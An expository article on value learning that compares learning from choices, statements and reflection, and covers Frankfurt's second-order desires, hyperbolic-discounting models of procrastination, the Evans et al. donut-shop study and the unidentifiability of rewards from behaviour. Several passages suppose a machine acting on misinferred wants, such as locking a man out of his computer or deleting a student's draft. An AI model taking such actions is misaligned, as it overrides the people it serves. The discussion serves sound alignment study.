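# Revealed Behaviour, Stated Preferences and Second-Order Preferences as Targets for Value Learning

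## Three ways to learn what a person wants, and three cases where they disagree

In value learning, a machine infers what a person wants from data about that person, instead of a programmer writing the goal by hand. The data can be what the person does, what she says, or what she would endorse after thinking it over. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem because goals written by hand tend to go wrong. Taylor (2016) gives the example of asking a machine to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. People easily understand the request, but naive attempts to turn it into a formal objective usually reward behaviour that nobody intended. Taylor also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that human values are at best "very difficult to pin down".

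The programmer would have to write a reward function, which economists call a utility function. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method, a common way of training language models, emerged for tasks where such a function is hard to design. In value learning, the machine fits the function to data. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that some authors call such a machine a value-loading agent.

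### What goes in and what comes out

Economists traditionally start from choices. They record the options a person had and the ones she took, and from this they infer a ranking of those options, her *revealed preference*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because one can infer what a person prefers from what she picks, and also express how much she prefers it as a number. The number comes from a utility function. A family of theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if a ranking obeys certain axioms of rationality, some utility function represents it.

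The corresponding method in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To use it, the designer has to assume a *planner*, the process that turns wants into actions, which may be perfectly rational or biased. Many recommender systems use a cruder version of the same idea. They show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that users find those items most rewarding.

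Since people slip, the usual planner allows for noise. The most common model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ rises exponentially with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity she always takes the best option.

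A machine can also learn from language. Here the data are survey answers, instructions, conversation, or judgements about which of two options is better, and the output is a *stated preference*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly belongs here, because a rater who chooses the better of two chatbot answers is reporting a judgement and will not have to rely on the answer herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such direct comparisons as stated preferences, and note that researchers have extended the Boltzmann formula to them and to spoken or written utterances. Language can also convey reasons, conditions, and wishes about oneself, which a list of purchases can't.

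Learning from reflection takes a more awkward input, which combines whatever data describe the person now with a specification of a thinking process. The specification sets how long she thinks, what information she gets and whom she may talk to. The output is her *reflective preference*, meaning what she would endorse at the end of the process. Sometimes a person can go through the process herself, over a weekend or with a counsellor. For anything more ambitious, the machine has to predict what she would endorse, so the output is a forecast about something that never happens. Designers who specify different processes can get different outputs for the same person.

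### Wanting a desire and wanting it to win

People have wants about their own wants, and all three procedures have to handle them somehow. In the best-known account, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argues that persons differ from other creatures because they can form desires about their desires.

Lecture notes from Pomona College define Frankfurt's terms. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have some first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be her will.

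Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it, using the example of a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to crave the drug because he thinks he would understand his patients better if he felt what they feel. But he has no wish to take it and doesn't want the craving to lead him to. *Compatibilism*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, contrasts him with someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work and wants that desire to determine what she does.

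Frankfurt describes three addicts. The *unwilling addict* has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain and struggles to do so, but he takes the drug anyway. He can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", a phrase that *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) quotes. The *wanton addict* may feel both desires just as strongly but does not care which one he acts on. The *willing addict* is content. If his craving faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

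A log of doses taken could be identical for all three men. To tell them apart, a machine would need data on what they say, how the unwilling addict struggles, or what the willing addict does when his craving weakens.

In value learning the usual term is *second-order preference*, or meta-preference: a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. The term covers both the doctor's wish and the unwilling addict's, although the two are very different. A machine that helped people act on every desire they wanted to have would bring the doctor his drug. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not proposing a way to measure what people want. But Rostbøll reads the hierarchy as an attempt to show that some desires are more truly the agent's own than others, and that idea, which philosophers dispute, makes second-order preferences a tempting target for a machine to learn.

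### The smoker, the report writer and the listener

Consider three people.

A woman smokes every day and says she wants to quit. If she means it, she is a milder version of the unwilling addict.

A man plans each evening to write his report the next day, and each day he does something else. His ranking of the two options reverses as they get closer, which economists call *time inconsistency*. They call him *naive* if he doesn't foresee the reversal and *sophisticated* if he does. A sophisticated procrastinator might use a *commitment device*, an arrangement that restricts or penalises his later choices, such as a promise to pay a friend fifty pounds for every day he doesn't write a page.

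Another woman plays pop at home and wants to come to love classical music. She enjoys the pop and isn't struggling against an addiction. She fits Frankfurt's scheme badly. According to the MIT handout, wanting a desire to be effective entails already having that desire, and she has hardly any desire to hear a string quartet. So she has no second-order volition in the strict sense. But she differs from the doctor because she would be glad to act on the taste once she had it.

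| | From choices | From language | From reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | She prefers smoking | She prefers to quit | Probably to quit, though she might decide that the pleasure is worth the risk |
| Report writer | He prefers almost anything to the report | He prefers to write it, tomorrow | Probably to write it, unless he concludes that it isn't worth writing |
| Listener | She prefers pop | Pop for this evening; classical music as a taste to acquire | Depends on whether the process includes the listening that would change her taste |

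The last column is guesswork, since none of the three people has gone through any specified process of reflection. The other columns are less clear-cut than they look. The report writer's evening planning is also behaviour, so a learner that treats calendar entries as choices has evidence on both sides even if he says nothing. The smoker will say yes if asked at eight in the morning whether she wants a cigarette. The listener gives sincere answers to two different questions, one about tonight and one about the kind of person she would like to be, and a machine that learns from language still has to work out which answer should guide it.

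### Why noise does not explain the disagreement

In an early post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong argued against the hope that each of these people has one true set of preferences and merely acts on it unreliably. The post lists human traits that do not easily fit a model of "true preferences + noise". It probably dates from 15 September 2016 or earlier, since he linked to it from a post of that date, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*.

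Armstrong's list begins with procrastination, where people put off tasks that they would generally prefer to get on with. His addicts differ a little from the smoker, because they may both say and show that they want to stay addicted. Had they never started, the same people would have said and shown that they never wanted to. Their choices match their statements in either history, but their preferences conflict between the two histories. The closest case to the listener, though not an exact match, is the person who wishes to be consistent and fails. Roughly the reverse case is young people who do not want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Armstrong also includes people who are prejudiced and would rather not be, people who take on the preferences of their social group, people who want to keep a belief (a religious one, say), and the fact that most people who survive a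 suicide attempt never try again. He lists the tension between stated and revealed preferences separately.

The Boltzmann formula makes it easy to see why noise fails for the smoker. Suppose that on each occasion she either smokes ($s$) or abstains ($a$). Then

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[U(s) - U(a)]\right)}$$

If she really wants to abstain, $U(s) - U(a)$ is negative, so $P(s)$ is below one half for every positive $\beta$ and exactly one half at $\beta = 0$. Noise can explain a would-be quitter smoking on four occasions out of ten, but not plausibly on ninety-nine out of a hundred. A learner fitted to the ninety-nine would estimate $\beta\,[U(s) - U(a)] = \ln 99$, about 4.6, and infer that she prefers to smoke.

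Suppose the same learner also gets data on what she says. Asked a hundred times whether she would rather smoke or quit, she says "quit" ninety-nine times. Fitted to these answers alone, the difference is again about 4.6, but in favour of quitting. If the learner pools both sets of data with a single $\beta$, they cancel and the fitted difference is zero. This implies that she is indifferent, which matches neither her behaviour nor her words. A designer can break the tie by giving actions a higher or lower $\beta$ than statements, but then the designer's choice, rather than the data, determines which preference the learner infers.

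Armstrong makes much the same complaint about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine models the human as knowing the true reward function and wanting to maximise it. He sees nothing in the design that favours either revealed or stated preferences. Which of them the machine favours depends on its model of human rationality, and that model starts from a false premise, because people don't properly know their own reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a compatible view from psychology. People depart from optimal choice in systematic ways, such as framing effects and loss aversion, and a model with only random error leaves these out.

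Armstrong worries that such conflicts are very hard to resolve in a principled way from observed behaviour. As a remedy, he suggests that the machine explicitly model people's meta-preferences.

### Evidence about values, or a definition of them

So far the procedures look like competing ways to measure the same thing. One can also use a procedure quite differently, and how it is used determines how much harm an odd result does.

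A thermometer gives evidence about temperature, which exists independently of the reading. If it reads forty degrees in a snowstorm, the sensible conclusion is that the thermometer is broken. The post *Learning values, or defining them?* gives a contrasting example, a football match with no clear winner. Everyone already knows all the relevant facts, and not even a god could be expected to have a definite answer about who won. If people want a winner, they have to adopt a rule that determines one.

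According to the same post, many proposals for learning human values are presented as thermometers, with a procedure $P$ that measures an underlying true reward $R$ that humans already have. The post argues that most of these proposals actually use $P$ to define what human values are. Claiming that people have true rewards independently of $P$ would take much more argument.

If the smoker's choices are *evidence* of what she wants, the machine can allow for the possibility that they are misleading. It can weigh her smoking against what she says, ask her more questions, or hold off acting while it remains unsure. If her choices *define* what she wants, then she wants to smoke, and a helpful machine keeps her supplied with cigarettes. It learns nothing from her protests, because this definition excludes what she says.

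The other procedures work no better as definitions. If the report writer's evening statements define his wants, the machine may lock him out of everything except his word processor at nine the next morning. He will object, and because his objection is also a statement, the definition needs a rule about which statements count. In the listener's case, suppose the machine acts on a simulated reflection that includes ten years of concerts. The simulated listener may end up finding pop unbearable, which gives the machine a reason to remove it from the shelves of the actual listener, who still enjoys it.

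If a procedure defines what a person wants, its output cannot be wrong, although engineers can implement the procedure badly and a machine can mispredict the output. The verdicts in the table, which would be puzzling as measurements of what a person wants, then become the machine's goals.

Armstrong points out in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that a machine can affect which meta-preferences a person endorses through its choice of questions. A leading question biases the answers when they are used as evidence of what the person wants. If the answers instead define what the person wants, a leading question changes the machine's goal, possibly to one that is easier to satisfy.

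Some researchers deliberately try to define values. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents ambitious value learning as a proposed solution to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, as opposed to computing it. A solution may therefore assume infinite computing power or an unlimited supply of questions to a human. The project is legitimate, but it demands a lot of the designers. They have to notice any bad verdict the definition gives before a machine runs on it, because the machine will have no standard by which that verdict is bad.

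Treating the procedures as evidence of what a person wants requires a known connection between the two. For the thermometer, physics supplies the connection, and other instruments can check it. For the smoker, the connection is the planner, and somebody has to decide whether it should treat her cigarettes as things she wanted or as mistakes. That decision is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which behaviour cannot confirm or refute. So a designer who treats the procedures as evidence still partly defines what the person wants, but does so inside the planner, where it is harder to see.

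The listener may also have no settled preference to measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. If they are right, the question of whether she really prefers classical music may not have an answer yet, at least until she has listened more.

An exchange in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants* shows how hard this problem is to avoid. One participant rejects any AI design that would act as if a person had certain values just because current models imply that she does, since those models may rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy. The reply is that some definition of preferences is unavoidable, that it cannot be behavioural, and that its components should be sought in the human brain. That would give the machine evidence beyond what the smoker does and says, but someone would still have to decide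 which of the things found in her brain are her preferences and which are the addiction.

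## Inferring preferences from choices when self-control fails

To keep a machine from mistaking an addiction for a preference, a designer can include weakness of will in the machine's model of how people plan. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who give in to temptation, using a model small enough to work through by hand. Later research examines what happens when the designer specifies the wrong weakness or leaves the machine to infer it.

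### More data, same mistake

Evans and colleagues start from the Boltzmann planner, also called noisy-rational, and write its parameter $\beta$ as $\alpha$. Their expected utility covers the future as well as the present. For action $a$ in state $s$ it is

$$\mathrm{EU}_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s'}[a']\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the agent's next state and $a'$ is the action she takes there. She evaluates an action by adding its immediate value to the value she expects from her later actions.

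Each cigarette makes a learner that assumes this planner more confident that the smoker prefers smoking. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, that smoking is worth 1 more to her than abstaining or 1 less, with $\alpha = 1$. Under the first, she smokes with probability 0.73, and under the second, 0.27. Each cigarette therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by $e$, about 2.7, and ten in a row multiply them by about 22,000.

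A learner can predict a person's choices well and still fail to identify what she values. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. If the learner concludes that she loves smoking, it will correctly predict that she smokes tomorrow, so its forecasts won't reveal the mistake.

### A discount that makes plans come apart

To represent temptation, they let the agent discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. A reward that arrives after a delay $d$ counts for

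$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, which is worth only \$55. Move both payments thirty days into the future and the order flips, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, the agent switches back and takes the \$100.

Economists and computer scientists more often use exponential discounting, where the weight is $\gamma^d$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each extra day of delay then reduces the weight by the same proportion, so the ranking never flips. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates an old theorem that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property. Any other discount function can make an agent abandon a plan only because time has passed.

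A discount function doesn't settle how the agent plans, because she also needs some expectation of what she will do later. Evans and colleagues write $C$ for the probability that the time-inconsistent agent takes an action, and define it as

$$C(a;s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}, \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

The naive and the sophisticated agent differ only in how they simulate the later action $a'$. A naive agent draws it from $C(s', d+1)$, so she assumes her future self will weigh the options as she does today, from a distance. A sophisticated agent draws it from $C(s', 0)$, so she expects her future self to choose with the temptation immediately available. Because $d$ is zero when either agent acts, only the sophisticated agent predicts her own choices correctly.

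### The report writer's arithmetic

Suppose that writing the report costs the procrastinator 6 on the day he does it and pays him 10 the day after. Without discounting the job is worth 4 to him. With $k = 1$ he sees these values:

- write it today: $-6 + 10/2 = -1$
- write it tomorrow: $-6/2 + 10/3 \approx +0.33$
- never write it: $0$

So he plans to write it tomorrow. Tomorrow he faces the same three numbers and plans to write it the day after. If he is naive he can go on like this for ever, sincerely intending each evening to start in the morning. (With later dates on the menu he would plan further ahead, since writing it in two days' time is worth 0.5.)

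A sophisticated procrastinator with the same costs and payoff knows that tomorrow he will again value the work at $-1$ and put it off. He doesn't write the report either, but he also doesn't plan to. He looks like someone who doesn't care about the report, unless he is offered a way to commit himself to writing it.

A learner can also run the calculation backwards to infer the payoff $R$ from the man's behaviour. Suppose it knows that he is naive, that the work costs 6 and that $k = 1$. On Monday evening he plans to write the report on Tuesday, so $-3 + R/3$ must be above zero and $R$ must be above 9. Tuesday is the deadline, and he doesn't write it, so $-6 + R/2$ must be below zero and $R$ must be below 12. The learner can therefore infer that the payoff is between 9 and 12.

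The deadline matters. If he could still have put the work off to Wednesday, he would have done so for any payoff below 18, because Wednesday would have looked better than Tuesday. The learner therefore has to know which options he thought he had.

A model of a rational planner who doesn't discount can't explain the same evidence. The unwritten report implies a payoff below 6, so that the job isn't worth doing, while the evening plan implies a payoff above 6. Exponential discounting can't reconcile the two, because the value of doing the job tomorrow is then $\gamma(-6 + \gamma R)$, which always has the same sign as the value of doing it today, $-6 + \gamma R$. The learner has to treat either the plan or the lapse as noise. If its data include only the lapses, it infers that he doesn't want the report written.

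Adding noise to the model replaces the sharp limits of 9 and 12 with a probability, at each payoff, that the agent makes the plan and breaks it. With $\alpha = 2$ for both the decision to plan and the decision to work, this probability for a naive agent is 0.58 if the payoff is 10, 0.12 if it is 6 and 0.05 if it is 15. For an undiscounted rational planner it can't exceed 0.25 at any payoff or noise level, because he is as likely to do the work as to plan it. Five broken plans are therefore almost seventy times more probable under the naive model with a payoff of 10 than under the best rational model. A proper calculation would average over payoffs and noise levels, which would shrink that ratio, but the same kind of comparison is how a learner can find evidence of a bias in behaviour.

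The inference depends on seeing the plan, and Skalse and Abate give an example in which the agent's choices reveal it. Their agent, also with $k = 1$, can buy a gym membership (worth $-1$), then exercise ($-16$), then enjoy a benefit ($30$). Before she buys, the whole sequence is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home. The learner can infer from her bank statement that she preferred to exercise when she bought the membership, and from the gym's entry log that she later preferred not to.

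### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues use the example of a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One branch, D1, is slightly closer to the starting point, and the other, D2, is on the shortest route to the cafe. Alice sets off along that route, reaches D2 and goes in. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she wanted. If she wanted donuts, D1 was nearer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept going. A naive hyperbolic discounter could easily take this route, though. Suppose, for illustration, that donuts are worth 5 and the cafe 9, again with $k = 1$ but with delays in steps, and that D1 is six steps away, D2 seven and the cafe nine. At the start, the cafe's discounted value is 9/10 = 0.9, compared with 0.71 for D1 and 0.63 for D2, so Alice heads for the cafe. One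 step from D2, the donuts are worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the cafe, now three steps away, is worth 9/4 = 2.25, so she goes into D2 instead.

Beth has the same utilities but foresees this. If her detour takes ten steps, the cafe by that route is worth 0.82, which still beats D1, so she walks the extra step and never stands outside D2. If the cafe had been worth more than 10 to her, she could have taken the short route without giving in to D2.

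Their learner sees only the path. For each candidate agent $\theta = (p(s), U, Y, k, \alpha)$ it computes how probable that path would be, where $p(s)$ is what the agent believes about the world, $U$ her utilities, and $Y$ her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

with a uniform prior on a bounded range for each component. The result is a joint distribution over wants, beliefs, bias and noise, and each of these limits what the others can be. From Alice's walk the learner infers that she either acts very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she values the cafe more than the donuts, but not so much more that she would have walked past them. In the made-up numbers the cafe has to be worth between about 7.1 and 10.

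A learner that allows for false beliefs can explain Beth's detour in other ways. Suppose the noodle shop is shut. Beth may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. Her path is good evidence that she likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was shut.

In one example, an agent takes three walks, eating donuts on two and going to the cafe on the other. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe walk as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which does model it, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. This probability rises if high noise is given a lower prior probability. Her walk to the cafe was a detour like Beth's, which is hard to explain unless she was avoiding a temptation she would otherwise have given in to.

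"Prefers" here means that the cafe has the higher utility before discounting. The designers built that into the model by putting the discount in the planner instead of the utilities. Somebody else could describe the same walks as those of a woman who really does want a donut more whenever she is near one. Evans and colleagues give priority to the preference she has from a distance, as economists do when they judge welfare by long-run preferences.

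### Asking people what Alice wants

To test whether the inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. The subjects knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting a change or liking a long walk.

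The second experiment removed those hints. Thirty-one subjects explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without seeing earlier episodes or being told that the agent knew which shops were open. After the experimenters sorted the answers into categories, the same three explanations ranked highest for people and the model. But temptation no longer came first, because people more often suggested that the agent had been mistaken about a shop or preferred one branch to the other. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities. So neither people nor the model inferred weakness of will from a single odd route unless they already had evidence that the agent wanted something else.

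In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three walks with two donut meals, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this majority as agreement with the model's 0.59. Their reported 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split, and it is too narrow. For 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, so a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts, but it doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the cafe.

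All three experiments also use human judgement as the standard. Alice is a fictional agent shown as a path on a map, so her true preferences can't be checked. The experiments can therefore show that the model's inferences about temptation roughly match people's, but not that either are correct. The place names may also have contributed to the match, because anyone who reads "Vegetarian Cafe" and "Donut Store" has an idea which one people tend to regret. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

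### When the designer assumes the wrong bias

The damage from assuming the wrong planner depends on how it is wrong. Suppose the learner in the report-writer example has the wrong value of $k$. If a naive agent plans to do the work and then fails to do it on the last day, the payoff must lie between $6(1+2k)/(1+k)$ and $6(1+k)$.

| Assumed $k$ | Payoffs that fit the broken plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
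| 0.5 | 8 to 9 |
| 1 (correct) | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10.5 to 24 |

The true payoff is 10, so the learner undervalues the report if it assumes too little impatience and overvalues it if it assumes too much. But for every positive $k$ the inferred payoff exceeds the cost of 6, so the learner correctly concludes that he is better off with the report written, even when its estimate of the payoff is wrong.

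Mistaking one kind of bias for another can be much worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that can model only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

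Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in the planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed planner, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the planner predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The demonstrator departs from the planner at precisely the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems fair.

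Their second theorem is more hopeful. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for how the person really acts and $\tilde\pi$ for how the planner has her act. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. So a better planner puts a tighter limit on the error. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, and the intuition behind it is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate it. They also assume that ideal data would pin down a single reward, which sets aside the problem that many pairs of wants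 and planners can explain the same behaviour.

In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the errors in the assumed planner were small. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this real behaviour into the assumed planner, the inferred position of the pad got closer to the true one.

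This result is encouraging for inferring what clumsy people want, but it is less clear that it carries over to weak-willed people. The experimenters could check the inferred goal because they had placed the landing pad themselves, whereas we have no independently known goal for a smoker. They also model "myopia" as a lower exponential discount factor, which can make an agent settle for a nearby reward but, as the arithmetic above shows, can't make him plan to write a report and then refuse.

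A known bias can even help a learner infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes an agent near a hole with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational agent walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't tell from her path which one she wants. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Hong and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

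### Leaving the machine to find the bias

The machine might learn the bias itself, which could avoid the risk of picking it by hand. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with a neural network that imitates a planning process, which they trained on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents were optimal, and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version. They scored each learner by planning optimally for the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

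With no restrictions the idea fails outright, because a learner can't distinguish an agent who pursues a reward competently from one who pursues the opposite reward and always does the worst thing. Shah and colleagues tried two solutions. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 examples where the true reward was known. In the second, they started from a rational planner and adjusted it. On average over all twelve agents, the first version earned 89.5% of the maximum reward and the second about 86%. The same network earned 79.7% under an assumption of noisy rationality and 67.0% under an assumption of perfect rationality. Without the rational starting point, the second version earned 2.6%.

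Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they inferred the rewards of a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from flexibility. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion does. The exact planner earned 96.1% with the noise-free naive agent. The noisy naive agent, which is both tempted and erratic, is the closest in the experiment to a real procrastinator. With that agent, the exact planner earned only 47.7%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 98.5%.

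In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely remove the drawbacks of approximate planning by not using a planner. They train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are available. On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the network scored close to the maximum with every kind of agent. In a simulated robot task, it inferred that an object had to be picked up and moved, even though the demonstrations showed only reaching towards the goal, with no lifting. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

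Schwarzer and colleagues' method requires many examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward, and the people the machine later serves must behave in the same ways as those in the examples. A simulator can supply these labels automatically, but for smokers, someone would first have to label thousands of smoking histories with what each smoker really wanted, which is what the machine was supposed to infer. Schwarzer and colleagues list estimating those labels from other signals, such as stated preferences or facial expressions, as an open problem.

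Other recent work drops particular assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods treat a person's way of acting as fixed, and studies people who are still learning to act well. This approach could apply to procrastinators, since a naive one who has broken enough plans may start to expect the next failure, and his silence about the report then means something different. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality parameter $\beta$ across the human judgements used to train language models, depending on the response being judged, so that a learner can give less weight to a judgement that is probably biased. But as long as $\beta$ stays above zero, this can't make the learner treat a choice as evidence for the opposite preference, which the smoker's case requires.

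*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) infers which objects a driver tends to notice or overlook, so far with simulated drivers in real traffic scenes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) uses data from real people, 52 who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its planner looks a limited number of steps ahead, and that number depends on the situation. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, with effectively unlimited foresight, predicted the participants' next action correctly 55% of the time on the road and 63% on the highway. The new planner raised this to 65% and 72%.

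Prediction improved, but the inferred wants changed little. The rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, not much less than rewards from repeated runs of the same method correlated with each other. Kim and colleagues don't test which set of rewards is closer to what the participants wanted. The best predictions, 69% and 79%, came from a program that copies people's actions without inferring any reward.

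## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Evans and colleagues' learner could infer weakness of will from a walk to a donut shop because its designers had given it a short list of ways people plan. In every one, the person pursues what they want, with more or less noise and impatience. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that has no such list and must infer at once what the person wants and how they plan. They prove that the person's behaviour is then consistent with any set of wants, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

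### Four smokers with the same habits

The setup is generous to the learner, which is given both how the world responds to the person's actions and her whole *policy* $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Speaking is an action too, so the policy can include everything she would say, and observing her for longer would add no information. The only unknowns are the reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and the planner $p$. Any pair for which $p(R) = \pi$ fits the evidence perfectly.

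The smoker who says she wants to quit fits at least four such pairs.

| Planner | What she wants | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Whatever she does, so she likes smoking | Supply cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | Anything but what she does, so she hates smoking | Take her cigarettes away |
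| Fixed rule: ignores rewards | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Weak-willed: gives in to cravings | To quit | Help her quit |

All four women smoke the same cigarettes and tell their doctor the same thing. The rational smoker says she wants to quit because saying so is worth 1 to her. The anti-rational smoker hates cigarettes, which seems right, but the same reasoning implies that she also hates her breakfast and her friends. A machine that used this reasoning would take those away as well.

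The fixed-rule planner is also enough to prove the general theorem. It returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change any ranking. If a rational person's choices in one environment don't make clear what she wants, the learner can watch her in others. When the planner is unknown, watching her in other environments doesn't help, because each of the four pairs already fits what she would do in every environment.

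This is a serious problem for a machine that acts on what it infers. Its *regret* is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for her and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. The proof takes the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst courses of action and reverses its sign, so that best and worst swap places. The machine's regrets under the two versions add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it. If a machine can only supply or withhold cigarettes, and can't tell whether she likes or hates them, it can do no better than choose at random.

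### Why Occam's razor doesn't help

Scientists usually reject silly hypotheses, such as the anti-rational smoker, by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A learner that uses this measure as a prior typically halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of program.

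The shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the smoker's behaviour can be made to output her policy by adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. A second instruction can turn the policy into a pair that merely copies it, for example by awarding 1 for every action in the policy and having the planner maximise immediate reward. Both instructions are short, so the rational, anti-rational and fixed-rule smokers, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, are all nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of her behaviour.

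A similar trick reverses the intended explanation by flipping the sign of every reward and having the planner flip it back before using it. The new pair produces exactly the same behaviour, including the slips, and its program is barely longer. But it implies that the weak-willed smoker wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

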